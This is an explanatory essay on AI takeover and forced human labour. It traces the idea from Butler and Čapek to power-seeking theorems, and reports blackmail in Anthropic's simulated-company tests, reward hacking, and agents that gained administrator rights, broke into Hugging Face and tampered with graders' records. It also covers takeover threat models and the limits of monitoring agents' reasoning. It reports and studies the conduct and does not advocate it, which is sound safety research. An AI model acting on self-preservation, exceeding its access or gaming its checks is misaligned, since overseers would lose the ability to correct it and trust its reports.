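# Could AI systems turn against their owners and make people work for them?

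## Owner control and machine control: the question and its terms

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems seize power from humans. In the popular version, the systems develop aims of their own, escape the companies that built them, and run the world with humans as their servants. A related fear is that AI systems will do exactly what their owners tell them, and a handful of owners will use them to rule everyone else.

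Different things would have to go wrong for owners to control people through AI than for AI systems to take control themselves, though people often confuse the two fears. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes between a group of people seizing power with the help of AI and AI systems seizing it themselves. Here, an owner is the person, company or state that legally holds an AI system and can instruct it, change it or switch it off. Owner control means that AI does what its owners want and the owners gain power over other people through it. Machine control means that AI systems steer resources and people towards ends that no owner chose and no owner can correct. The International AI Safety Report 2026 makes a similar distinction. According to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report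 uses "loss of control" to mean that systems operate outside anyone's control, so the term does not cover an AI system that faithfully serves a tyrant.

### Butler, Čapek and Wiener

The idea is older than the computer. Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, dated 13 June 1863, applied evolution to watches and steam engines. Butler argued that machines were improving far faster than animals or plants, that people were doing the improving, and that people would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected the machines to treat people kindly because they would still need people to feed them, repair them and build their successors. He thought this servitude had already begun, since more men every day were "bound down as slaves to tend them". He called for every machine to be destroyed, and added that if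 this was impossible, that proved his point. It is hard to tell how far he was joking.

The argument has a gap, because people can depend on something that does not control them. A town depends on its waterworks, but the waterworks have no goals towards which they steer the town. *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'* (Stock, 2026) has the same gap. Stock does not believe the doomsday stories, but points out that people already work late into the night on chips, power stations and data centres, which is just what a cunning AI system would ask of its servants. The observation is fair, but those people work for companies that pay them, chose the goal and could cancel the construction, so for now it describes employment by owners.

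The word "robot" has been linked to forced labour from the start. Karel Čapek took it from *robota*, an old word for servitude that Science Friday's *The Origin of the Word Robot* traces to central European serfdom. By his own 1933 account, given in English in Blackbird's *Inventing Roboti* (2022), he had thought of calling his artificial workers *Laboři* but found that too literal, and took *roboti* from his brother Josef.

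The robots in Čapek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, published in 1920, are made of flesh in a factory vat and sold as cheap labour. A robot costs three-quarters of a cent an hour, food included, and does the work of two and a half men. The managers cheerfully accept that every worker in the world will lose his job, and promise that goods will cost practically nothing within ten years. Later the robots revolt and kill everyone except Alquist, the head of the building department. They spare him because he "works with his hands like the Robots", and they want him to build for them. Soon they also need him to rediscover the formula for making robots, which has burned. Eight million robots have died within a year, and nobody else is left who might find it. Butler's and Čapek's machines thus have the same reason to keep people alive, because neither can reproduce without them. "The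 product of the human brain has escaped the control of human hands," Čapek told a London paper after the premiere, according to Popular Science's *The first 'robots' were made of flesh and bone*.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), took Butler's prediction seriously but argued that machines could harm their owners without revolting. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) starts from checkers programs that learned from past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the people who had programmed them. Wiener warned that such a machine may do its damage before anybody knows that it is time to switch it off, and that its makers may have given it only a rough imitation of their real purpose. His example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which bankrupts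 its owner by making bottles that can't be sold. Wiener also thought the wish for a perfect servant was contradictory, because "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He supposed that a clever Greek slave must often have controlled his less intelligent Roman master.

### Four cases

These scenarios differ in who is in charge, the owners or the AI systems, and in whether those in charge put everyone else to work or no longer need their work. This gives four cases.

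| | People put to work | People no longer needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Owners in charge** | A delivery company's software sets each driver's route, pace and pay, and drops drivers who refuse a shift | In the first act of *R.U.R.*, factories buy cheap robots and dismiss their workmen |
| **Machines in charge** | The robots of *R.U.R.* spare Alquist so that he can build for them | The same robots kill everybody else, having learnt to do everything themselves |

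The question of forced work concerns the left-hand column, but the right-hand column also matters because the progress that would make AI systems able to command people also makes human work easier to replace. The outcomes in the right-hand column can happen without any killing. Bales describes an AI system that pursues an unlimited goal and gathers resources until people can no longer feed and house themselves, though it never gives anyone an order.

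### What an AI agent is, and who can switch it off

The relevant systems are AI agents, which take a series of actions towards a goal using tools such as a browser, a payment card or email. A language model by itself is not an agent, because it only takes in text and produces text. A developer turns it into one by adding instructions, tools, a loop and stored notes.

Suppose an owner wants a plumber on Thursday for under $200. An ordinary program sends the model this instruction with a list of the tools it may request. The model produces a line of text requesting a web search. The program runs the search, adds the results to the text and sends it all back to the model. The model then produces a request to email one of the plumbers, and the program sends the email from the owner's account. This repeats until the model's output marks the job as finished or the program reaches a limit. The model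 typically keeps no record of the job between rounds, so the program has to save whatever the model will need on Thursday in a file and include it in the text again. Persistence, the ability to hold one goal and the relevant memory over days or months, across interruptions and restarts, therefore depends heavily on the software around the model.

That division of labour matters for control. The legal scholar Oren Perez points out in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that a model asked to send an email only outputs a request. Output that resists a shutdown likewise has no effect until the program carries it out. The program is conventional software, so somebody can revoke its password, close its account or cut its connection, whatever the model writes.

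How much agents do unsupervised varies a good deal. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, surveyed 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. To get in, a system had to:

- work with little supervision;
- break a broad objective such as "make money" into steps;
- change things in the world through tools;
- cope with vague instructions.

The index grades autonomy from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user only watches. Browser agents and deployed business agents reached level 5. The index uses words like "pursue" and "choose" as shorthand for what a computation does, without claiming intentions or consciousness, and this report uses "goal" in the same way.

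The power to shut down an AI agent is usually divided among several parties. Perez lists six places where an agent can be stopped: the model, the connections to tools, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the processors underneath, and the power supply. The company that provides the model typically controls the model and its servers. The business that uses the agent controls the connections to tools, and either it or a cloud company controls the program's server. Stopping an agent at one place can leave work running at another. If the provider cuts off the model, orders already sent still go through, and if the cloud company shuts down the program's server, the program can start again elsewhere. With HubSpot's Breeze, one of the agents in the index, a business customer configures the agent, HubSpot supplies the platform, and OpenAI provides the underlying model.

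A model provider can still shut off a model for all its users. In June 2026, the US government told the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Stop controls are less consistent among the agents built on top of models. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents, but none for four that act on their own, including Breeze. They read public documents and did not test the products, so some of the agents may have undocumented stop controls.

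A switch is also of little use if the owner does not know when to press it. According to Perez, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in an internal security test got onto the open internet in July 2026, and some 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. This is a real case of Wiener's worry about speed. Perez also describes the opposite failure, in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. Anyone who can impersonate the owner gets the owner's power, which is a problem for owner control as much as for machine control.

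### Three meanings of "making people work"

"AI will make people work for it" can mean at least three things, and they are not equally alarming.

The mildest way an AI system could get people to work for it is to hire them. A system with access to money would pay a wage to someone who could have taken another job. Bales notes that such employment need not much reduce people's power to build a decent life, and might increase it. Whether it amounts to domination, meaning illegitimate power over someone, depends on the account one accepts. On one account, the employer avoids domination only by using its power for the worker's benefit; on another, it is enough that the worker benefits. Bales leans towards the first, stricter account, but many human employers would also fail that test, so it is a poor guide to what is special about machines.

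Hard bargaining can also get work out of people who have nowhere else to go. Economists use the term "outside option" for what a worker can fall back on after refusing a job. A driver with rent due and only one delivery app in town has a bad outside option, so whoever runs the app can get more work out of him for less money without threatening him. Bales similarly observes that trade can be a way of wielding power, and that AI systems might use economic levers and manipulation where they do not use force.

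Compelled labour is work that people do because of force or the threat of it. This is the original sense of *robota* and what "enslave" properly refers to. For an AI system, it is not obviously the best way to get work out of people, since they may retaliate, try to shut the system down, or turn other AI systems against it.

The three differ in what happens to a person who refuses, so the same phone message, "be at the loading dock at six", could belong to any of them.

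### What each kind of control would need

For machines to take charge and compel people to work, six things would have to hold together:

1. Goals of its own. The system pursues something that no owner set. (Money and survival help with almost any goal, so it might seek them as instrumental goals, that is, as means.)
2. Persistence. It holds on to that goal for months or years, through restarts and replacements.
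3. Resources. It gets money and computing power, and some way to own things or make contracts, if only through a human front.
4. A use for human labour. There is work that people do better or more cheaply than the machines available to it.
5. Means of compulsion. It can make refusal costly enough that people obey.
6. Escape from correction. Everyone who could stop it fails to, for as long as the arrangement lasts.

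Bales ends with a list of ten claims that covers much of the same ground. One that is easy to overlook is that people will voluntarily hand substantial power to goal-driven systems. In 2024 he judged that the arguments for the most extreme claims were still speculative.

The whole chain can be no more likely than its least likely step, but the steps affect one another. For instance, a system that has escaped correction has more time to gather money. As a system grows stronger, it becomes more able to compel people to work but may stop needing their labour. Bales calls the range in which a system can compel people and still has a use for their work the "Goldilocks zone", and leaves open whether it exists. If capabilities grow gradually, AI systems should pass through this range at some point. But any system able to overpower people may already do their jobs better than they can. That would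 offer little reassurance, because machine control that simply pushes people aside requires neither a use for their labour nor the means to compel it.

Owner control requires much less than machine control. Owners are people, companies and states, so they already have goals, bank accounts, legal standing and the patience to wait years for a result. They still need AI that reliably obeys them and is good enough to direct or replace workers. They also need the rest of society to be unable to resist, either because workers have poor alternatives or because courts, voters and rivals fail to restrain the owners. They don't have to use force. If engineers succeed in building AI systems that never depart from their owners' wishes, they will block machine control at its first step but also give owners the obedient AI they lacked.

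## How an AI system could come to have goals of its own

People who call a machine self-interested may mean either of two things. They may mean that it acts as if it were pursuing a goal, choosing whatever brings some result closer and finding another way when somebody blocks the first. Or they may mean that it has welfare, so that things can go well or badly for the machine itself, as they can for a dog but not for a kettle. Either can exist without the other. A newborn baby can suffer but can't pursue a goal, while a chess program pursues checkmate very effectively but, as far as anyone can tell, is no worse off when it loses.

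A takeover depends on how an AI system behaves, not on whether it has feelings. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney represents an AI agent's goals as a ranking of possible outcomes, and a system that feels nothing can have such a ranking. A system without welfare could still empty a bank account, though people might owe AI systems better treatment if they did turn out to have welfare.

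But systems can pursue goals to different degrees. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, puts a thermostat at the low end of this scale. A cleverer thermostat might also control the windows, and one very far along the scale would renovate the house, pay for research and build a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees. Much useful software could stay near the simple end. Grace imagines a housekeeping robot made of an enormous number of if-then rules. It would reliably tidy a house but never find new ways to do it, because, unlike the systems in the takeover argument, it doesn't search for them.

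### Mistakes in training

Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions, a scoring rule gives the results a number called the reward, and the training software adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Whoever chooses the scoring rule may leave out things that people care about. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (David Thorstad, 2026) collects some examples. One agent had to water tomatoes, and its reward depended on how few dry tomatoes it could see, so it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another had to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and its reward depended on how high the top of the red brick was when it let go, so it learned to stand the red brick on end. Wiener's bottle factory, which bankrupts its owner by making too many bottles, also has a goal that leaves out something its owner cares about.

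The training software uses the reward to adjust the agent, but the agent may end up pursuing the reward itself, the developers' purpose, or something else that happened to accompany both during training. Researchers call this last case goal misgeneralisation, and it can happen even when the scoring rule is correct. In one experiment that Thorstad describes, an agent trained to open chests with keys came to collect keys for their own sake. When put somewhere with plenty of keys, it gathered them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to chop down trees as fast as possible in a place full of them, and then deforested places it had not seen before.

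These were simple programs in simple environments, and none of them had anything to gain from power over people. These cases show that both kinds of mistake happen, but not how large the mistakes become in a system trained on much of what people have written. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann argued in a 2024 position paper that the mistakes could become very large if developers train much more capable systems the way they train today's. They argued that such systems could learn to deceive the people scoring them, carry unintended goals into new situations, and seek power to achieve those goals.

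### Competition between systems

Unintended goals could also spread without a mistake in anyone's training run. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that even non-living things can evolve if they vary, copies resemble their originals, and some variants leave more copies than others. AI systems meet these conditions when companies release many versions, build new ones from those that sell and drop the rest.

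Suppose two firms sell purchasing agents. One agent asks its owner before placing each order, while the other places orders first and reports them afterwards. If customers find the second agent faster and buy more copies of it, both firms will model their next product on it. After enough rounds, the market may consist of agents that are hard to interrupt, though no firm intended this. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between armies to favour systems that replace people, deceive them and gain power over them. He calls such systems selfish in the sense that biologists call genes selfish, which refers to behaviour, not feelings.

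Customers do the selecting, and they can see some of what they are buying, which weakens the selection argument. Grace observes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways, and thinks that buyers of AI systems may have similar tastes. An agent that spends its owner's money on things the owner didn't want will lose customers. But Grace still expects the market to end up with systems that are more independent than is good for society, because part of the harm falls on people who aren't the buyers. The selection argument is therefore most convincing where owners profit and other people are harmed. In those cases the owners are in control at first, and the machines take control only if the owners lose the ability to change course.

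### Why survival and money suit almost any goal

An AI system could also come to have goals of its own even if nothing goes wrong in training. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) begins with a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. The robot will win no more games if somebody unplugs it. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to prevent the unplugging, even though nobody gave it an instinct for survival. It also has a reason to keep programmers away, because it would win less chess if they reprogrammed it to play draughts. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), a text on Omohundro's website, adds that the robot would benefit from more computing power and from money for chess books and tutors. It could also make copies of itself and spread them around, so that losing one would matter less.

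The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this into the instrumental convergence thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). A final goal is what a system pursues for its own sake, and Bostrom claims that systems with very different final goals will share many instrumental ones. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the ones he proposed: preserving itself, keeping its goals unchanged, improving its own thinking, and acquiring better technology and resources. He combined this with his orthogonality thesis, that a highly intelligent system can have almost any final goal. His usual example is a system that turns everything it can reach into paperclips.

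Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. Developers build a very capable system. Its intelligence does not guarantee that its final goal is one they would approve of.
2. The system can predict how its actions will affect the goal.
3. Whatever the goal is, the system will probably do better if it keeps running, keeps the same goal, and gets more money, computing power and knowledge.
4. The system will therefore tend to choose actions that secure these things.
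5. People want some of the same resources, and also want to be able to switch the system off or change it. The system thus has a reason to get in their way.

Step 3 depends on how far into the future the goal extends. The goal of Omohundro's chess robot covers all its future games, but Grace points out that someone who cares only about winning the current timed game should not spend that time gathering resources to play better chess. Similarly, an agent that has to find a plumber by Thursday has little use for large sums of money. Step 4 assumes that the system searches for ways to achieve its goal and that nothing else it values outweighs using them.

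An instrumental goal counts as a goal that no owner set, even when the final goal is exactly what the owner asked for. Such a goal need not lead to machines taking control. If an owner told an AI system to corner the market in copper, a system that gathered money and influence for that purpose would be acting as the owner intended. The problem arises if the system also calculates that weakening the owner's power to stop it would help it corner the market.

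### What the power-seeking theorems count

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) responded to sceptics who had long suspected that such arguments read human instincts into software. Their proof does not assume any instincts. It uses a Markov decision process, a standard model from reinforcement learning. The model consists of a set of states, the actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward function, which assigns a number to each state. An optimal policy is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible.

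They define the power of a state as how well an agent starting there could do, on average, over many different reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V(s) is the total reward that an optimal policy would collect from s onwards. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward the agent gets for its current state, and the fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step.

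Suppose a warehouse robot will end up permanently in one of four states: switched off, at the loading dock, in the aisles, or at the charger. If it stays on, it can choose any of the last three. Suppose also that its reward function gives each state a reward between 0 and 1, drawn at random and independently of the others. Each state is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutting down is best for one quarter of the possible reward functions and staying on is best for three quarters.

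The definition of power gives a similar answer. A robot that has shut down gets whatever reward that one state happens to carry, which is 1/2 on average. A robot that is still on can take the best of three draws, which averages 3/4. (With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, this figure always equals the share of reward functions that favour staying on, though the two measure different things.)

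The general proof uses rearrangements of fixed rewards instead of random draws. Suppose four different rewards, say 9, 6, 4 and 1, are assigned to the four states in every possible order. Only six of the 24 orders give the 9 to the switched-off state. By "most reward functions", Turner and colleagues mean most rearrangements of the same rewards. They prove that if an agent maximises its average reward over unlimited time and has at least three such resting places to choose from, then for any one of them, most rearrangements favour ending up somewhere else. A shutdown state is a resting place from which nothing else is reachable, so most rearrangements favour avoiding it. With a hundred resting places, only one rearrangement in a hundred would favour shutdown. In Pac-Man, where death leads to a single final screen and staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open, most reward functions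 favour staying alive, including many that have nothing to do with the game's real score.

This is a count of reward functions, not of the AI systems that training would produce, and developers don't choose reward functions at random. If the warehouse owner gives the robot a high reward for switching off at closing time, and the training works, the robot will switch off, even though most other reward functions would have kept it running. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements of the rewards are more likely than others in practice and that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but they suspect that rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find.

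Counting the possible results of training can also badly mislead us about which is likely. A neural network trained on about a thousand four-digit additions can learn to add numbers it has never seen, even though nearly all the input-output rules that fit those thousand sums give wrong answers everywhere else. Training evidently favours some rules over others, so we can infer very little about the chance of getting a bad rule from how many bad rules there are.

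Two later papers bring the theorems closer to real systems. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a sequel by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, drops the assumption of optimal behaviour and extends the result to many ways of making decisions. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar address training. They assume that the agent learns a reward function at random, with equal probability, from all those under which its behaviour in training would have been optimal. If nobody ever switched the warehouse robot off during training, the training would not determine what value the robot places on being off, and it might have learned any value. This is a reasonable worry about situations that training never covered. But Krakovna and Kramar assume equal probabilities for simplicity, and the example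 of addition gives a reason to doubt that assumption.

### When one option gives more power than another

Tarsney wanted a version that does not depend on the formal framework of reinforcement learning. He imagines an agent whose goals are drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance, and asks which of two options it would be more likely to choose. On his account, an option gives more power if it leaves the agent able to bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes.

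Sometimes the comparison is easy. If one option leaves open everything that another does and more, the random agent is more likely to choose it. If an option widens the agent's possibilities in every direction, as extra money roughly does, the agent is almost certain to choose it and would accept a small risk of a bad result to get it. Staying on usually meets the first condition, because a system that stays on can either do nothing, which has much the same effect as shutting down, or do something else.

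Most real choices involve trade-offs, though, and Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can cover them all and still predict what a random agent would do. His proof works with any number of outcomes from three upwards. With four, suppose the agent can either rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely, or raise the probability of one outcome to a half, leaving a sixth for each of the rest. Count a good outcome as 1 and a bad one as 0. The best that each option offers is then:

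| | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome to a half |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent with three good outcomes and one bad** | 1 | 5/6 |
| **Agent with one good outcome and three bad** | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that dislikes only one of the possible results chooses the option that rules it out, while an agent that likes only one takes a chance on getting it. Someone who doesn't know which kind of agent they are dealing with can't predict its choice by asking which option gives more power.

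The difficulty disappears when one of the options is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other option could serve an agent better, whatever its goals, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney concludes that the convergence thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining such power. It predicts much less about agents in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't hope to come close to absolute power, and where seeking power is risky and rules out pleasant alternatives such as a quiet private life. This is reassuring about today's agents, but it means the prediction becomes most reliable when the system is already hardest to correct.

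Power in Tarsney's sense also need not come at other people's expense. In his example, a group of friends ordering pizza are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping just by suggesting it, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Parties compete for power only when they want different things and won't give way.

### From useful power to catastrophic power

Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, built the best-known argument from power-seeking to catastrophe, and presented it in a 2022 talk. In Thorstad's restatement, it has six premises about what will happen by 2070:

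- It will become possible and affordable to build AI agents powerful enough to matter.
- There will be strong incentives to build them.
- Aligned agents of this kind will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
- Some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
- The problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power.
- This loss will be an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

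Thorstad's main complaint is that the argument conflates three claims. The first, which is easy to accept, is that power would be useful to agents with many different goals. The second is that agents will actually pursue power, which doesn't follow from the first because they may have other goals that conflict with doing so. The argument needs a third, much stronger claim, that a wide range of agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad uses himself as an example. Money is useful to him and he hopes to receive his salary every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, and like most people he finds the prospect of ruling the world rather unappealing.

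Misalignment need not lead to catastrophe, because it can be trivial. An AI system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to care far too little about people losing power, or so much about something else that their loss hardly counted. Thorstad doubts that training mistakes are that large in systems with a rich understanding of what people mean. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

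Thorstad also objects to the theorems with an example in which machines can retire to a "Dreamland", and the same objection applies to the warehouse robot. Suppose the robot had ten standby modes that it could enter but never leave, instead of one switched-off state, and each mode had its own random reward. Ten of the thirteen final states would then leave the robot out of action, so about 77% of reward functions would favour going out of action. Either engineers can solve the shutdown problem by adding useless standby modes, or the robot would value all ten modes much alike, in which case counting states was never a good guide to its behaviour.

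Thorstad's other example is a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with these values swapped would rob her, but that doesn't mean Thorstad could easily have become a robber. If blackmail and murder are added to the options, many more rearrangements of the values favour crime, but he is no more likely to commit any of these crimes.

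These objections seriously weaken the counting argument but do less damage to Omohundro's, which requires no counting. The chess robot's reason for staying on comes from its goal, since it can't win games while unplugged. *The Veto Variable* defends convergence in a similar way, deriving an incentive without assuming how goals are distributed. It concedes, though, that knowing an incentive's direction but not its strength isn't enough to make a prediction. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who is more sceptical, reaches a similar conclusion. He argues that random desires bias agents towards certain choices without guaranteeing them, and that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

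The best reply to Thorstad is that he asks the argument to prove more than it has to. He wants evidence that a wide range of agents would be likely to go to catastrophic lengths. Carlsmith's premise is only that some misaligned agents would seek power in high-impact ways, and one sufficiently capable system might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Tarsney says a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about. His case holds only if people can't be very confident, before they release a new system, that training has removed this tendency.

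GPT-4o's answer gives little reason for that confidence. It is evidence that the model can tell right from wrong in a conversation, but a swindler can tell right from wrong too. Thorstad himself mentions that an agent with bad goals would have reason to hide them. His comparison with the old lady also takes for granted that training will do for a machine what upbringing did for him. Experiments can partly show what agents do when someone tries to stop them, and researchers have now run some.

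The reply is also limited, because it shifts the burden of proof without estimating the risk. And if many capable systems exist, those without such ambitions could help to stop the one that has them. Carlsmith's later essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* makes the conditions more explicit. A takeover attempt is rational only if the system can plan, has goals of a suitable kind, and has incentives that favour the attempt overall, including a realistic chance of success. A system might therefore behave well for years and stop when its chances of success improved.

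The least controversial of Carlsmith's six premises is that people will have an incentive to build capable agents, since companies already sell agents that work with hardly any supervision. How hard alignment will be is disputed. Tarsney says it is unclear, while Grace is more hopeful because AI systems have learned extremely well what human faces look like and may learn human values just as closely. She makes an exception for a system that understands its situation and fakes the right values until it is free to act, because its real goals could be almost anything. It is also unsettled how strong the drive for power would be, and whether a system that had it could overcome everyone who resisted.

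None of the six premises is about making people work. Tarsney lists enslaving people as one way an AI system might stop them threatening its power, but also lists wiping them out, which would serve the same purpose. A system seeking resources might also find it easier to trade for them than to take them. Instrumental convergence could give a system a reason to stop people interfering with it, but the system would need a further reason to make them work.

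## What current AI systems show about goals and persistence

AI agents have repeatedly broken rules that their owners meant them to keep, and the best can now finish jobs that would take a skilled person a working day. But none of the tests and incidents below shows an agent continuing a project of its own from one job to the next. The evidence therefore bears differently on two claims that sceptics of takeover stories often make, that today's AI systems have no goals of their own and that they can't work at anything for long.

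An AI system's goal may come from its prompt, the text it receives for a particular job, or from training, which leaves tendencies that the system brings to every job. An agent that lies to finish a spreadsheet and then stops is a bad assistant, but an agent that started a project nobody asked for and resumed it in its next job would be much closer to what people fear.

### Blackmail in a simulated company

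Anthropic published the best-known tests in June 2025 as *Agentic Misalignment*. Its researchers put each of 16 models in charge of the email at a made-up firm and usually told it to promote American industrial competitiveness. The model could learn from the emails that an executive planned to replace it at five o'clock that afternoon and was having an affair. The researchers had left blackmail as nearly the only way to stop him. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

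The prompt gave the model a goal and the emails then threatened that goal, which supplied much of the motive. But many models still resorted to blackmail when the planned replacement would have pursued the same goal, so something from training made them act as if being replaced were bad in itself. When there was neither a threat nor a conflict of goals, the misconduct almost disappeared.

The results also depended on whether a model treated the story as real. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it wrote that it was probably in a test. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion, in passages reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). That is strong wording, given that the story left the model only one way out. In the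 same passages, Anthropic said that models from every provider it tested had shown some willingness to do this kind of harm, and that it knew of no such case in real use.

Anthropic's next models did far better on this test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but it also remarked more often that it seemed to be in a test, which makes the improvement hard to interpret. No run continued past that afternoon, so the test can show that a model will do something drastic to avoid replacement, but not whether it would still be scheming the next day.

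### Tendencies that training leaves behind

A goal that comes from training is part of the model itself, so every new copy has it and it survives a restart even if the system keeps no memory. Evidence about such goals is therefore more relevant to persistence than it seems.

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models have consistent preferences by repeatedly asking them to choose between pairs of outcomes. A model that prefers A to B and B to C, for example, should also prefer A to C. If nearly all of a model's choices are consistent in this way, a utility function, which is a rule that gives each outcome a number, can describe them. The researchers found that more capable models made more consistent choices. They concluded that models develop value systems that nobody wrote down, and that correcting a model's outward behaviour may not be enough to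 steer it.

The study's forced choices would produce preferences even in a model that had none before, just as a survey with no "don't know" box does. A model also gives up nothing by answering a question, and its consistent answers could come from a consistent character learnt from human writing. A takeover would depend on whether a model gives something up, in the middle of a job, to get an outcome it ranks highly. The study shows stable tendencies that no prompt supplied, but it doesn't show that any model plans around them.

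Another suspicion is that training teaches models to please whatever grades their work. This is hard to test, because pleasing the grader and serving the user usually lead to the same behaviour. A model may write code in a certain style because the user likes it or because it scores well. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, separated the two motives in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They trained models a little further on invented documents in which the grader favoured one thing and the users or developers wanted another. A model that then did what the grader supposedly favoured could not have been doing so to serve the user.

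The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one training run, and the later versions sided more with the grader. This is an example of reward itself becoming the goal, which theorists had long worried about. The goal came from training, and the model would carry it from task to task. But the run included no safety training, so the result shows what reinforcement learning does when nothing counteracts it. The goal is also modest, because it gives a system a motive to cheat, but would give it a motive to seize power only if that let it control the grading.

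Why should training spread a habit that nobody rewards directly? *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) offers an answer that borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If copying is faithful, then from one generation to the next

change in a trait's average = covariance of the trait with success ÷ average success

Suppose an agent attempts a task ten times, and in five of those attempts it first searches the computer for files it wasn't given. Four of the five attempts with a search succeed, compared with two of the five without. If the next generation consisted only of copies of the six successful attempts, the share that searched would rise from a half to two thirds. Real training changes behavior in a similar way, but in much smaller steps repeated many times.

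The researchers first checked this in a toy system with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward depended only on an action's quality, not on the trait. The trait still spread when better actions tended to have it, and died out when worse actions did. They then tried the equation on small language models. Their result helps explain how an unwanted habit could grow in a training run where every reward looked sensible. It can't be used to predict which habits a given run will produce, because that depends on which habits happen to accompany success.

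### Agents that went looking for the answers

The largest real case is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. The AI agents involved were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to find a flaw in a piece of software and build a working attack on it. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that the agents were cheating by looking for the solutions online instead of solving the problems as intended.

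Many of the tasks may have been unsolvable. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever answered correctly. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised on an internal server. The agents rarely gave up, and an agent was more likely to join the board the longer it worked. In its analysis, OpenAI writes that persistence "is valuable, but can amplify misalignment".

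OpenAI also traced the habit to its training runs. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without access to the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it into its answer and received the reward, so training made that behaviour more likely. In another, the agent had to give a social media post a particular time, though the site had no way to set one. It gave itself administrator rights on its machine, changed the time and again received the reward. This sort of probing became more frequent over one of the runs that produced the model responsible for most of the break-in. That is roughly what the Price equation predicts, since an agent that probes will sometimes succeed where an obedient one can't.

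Some agents also tried to tamper with the record of what they had done. They were trying to fool automated graders, and OpenAI found little sign of attempts to fool people.

The prompt gave the agents the goal of solving the task. Training made them willing to break rules to do it, and messages left by other agents directly prompted some of them to do so. Nothing in OpenAI's analysis suggests an aim beyond the test. The company later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its public products, which could reduce the tendency to break into other systems more than a hundredfold. A system with a fixed ambition of its own would be unlikely to respond this way to added instructions unless it was hiding that ambition.

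These agents probably would not have hidden it, since their written reasoning was highly explicit about their attempts to deceive the graders. Later models may be less explicit. OpenAI's evaluations of one, Astra, found a substantial decline in how much its reasoning can reveal about possible misbehaviour, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring, which reads the agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before they got into Hugging Face, but that estimate depends on how readable the reasoning is.

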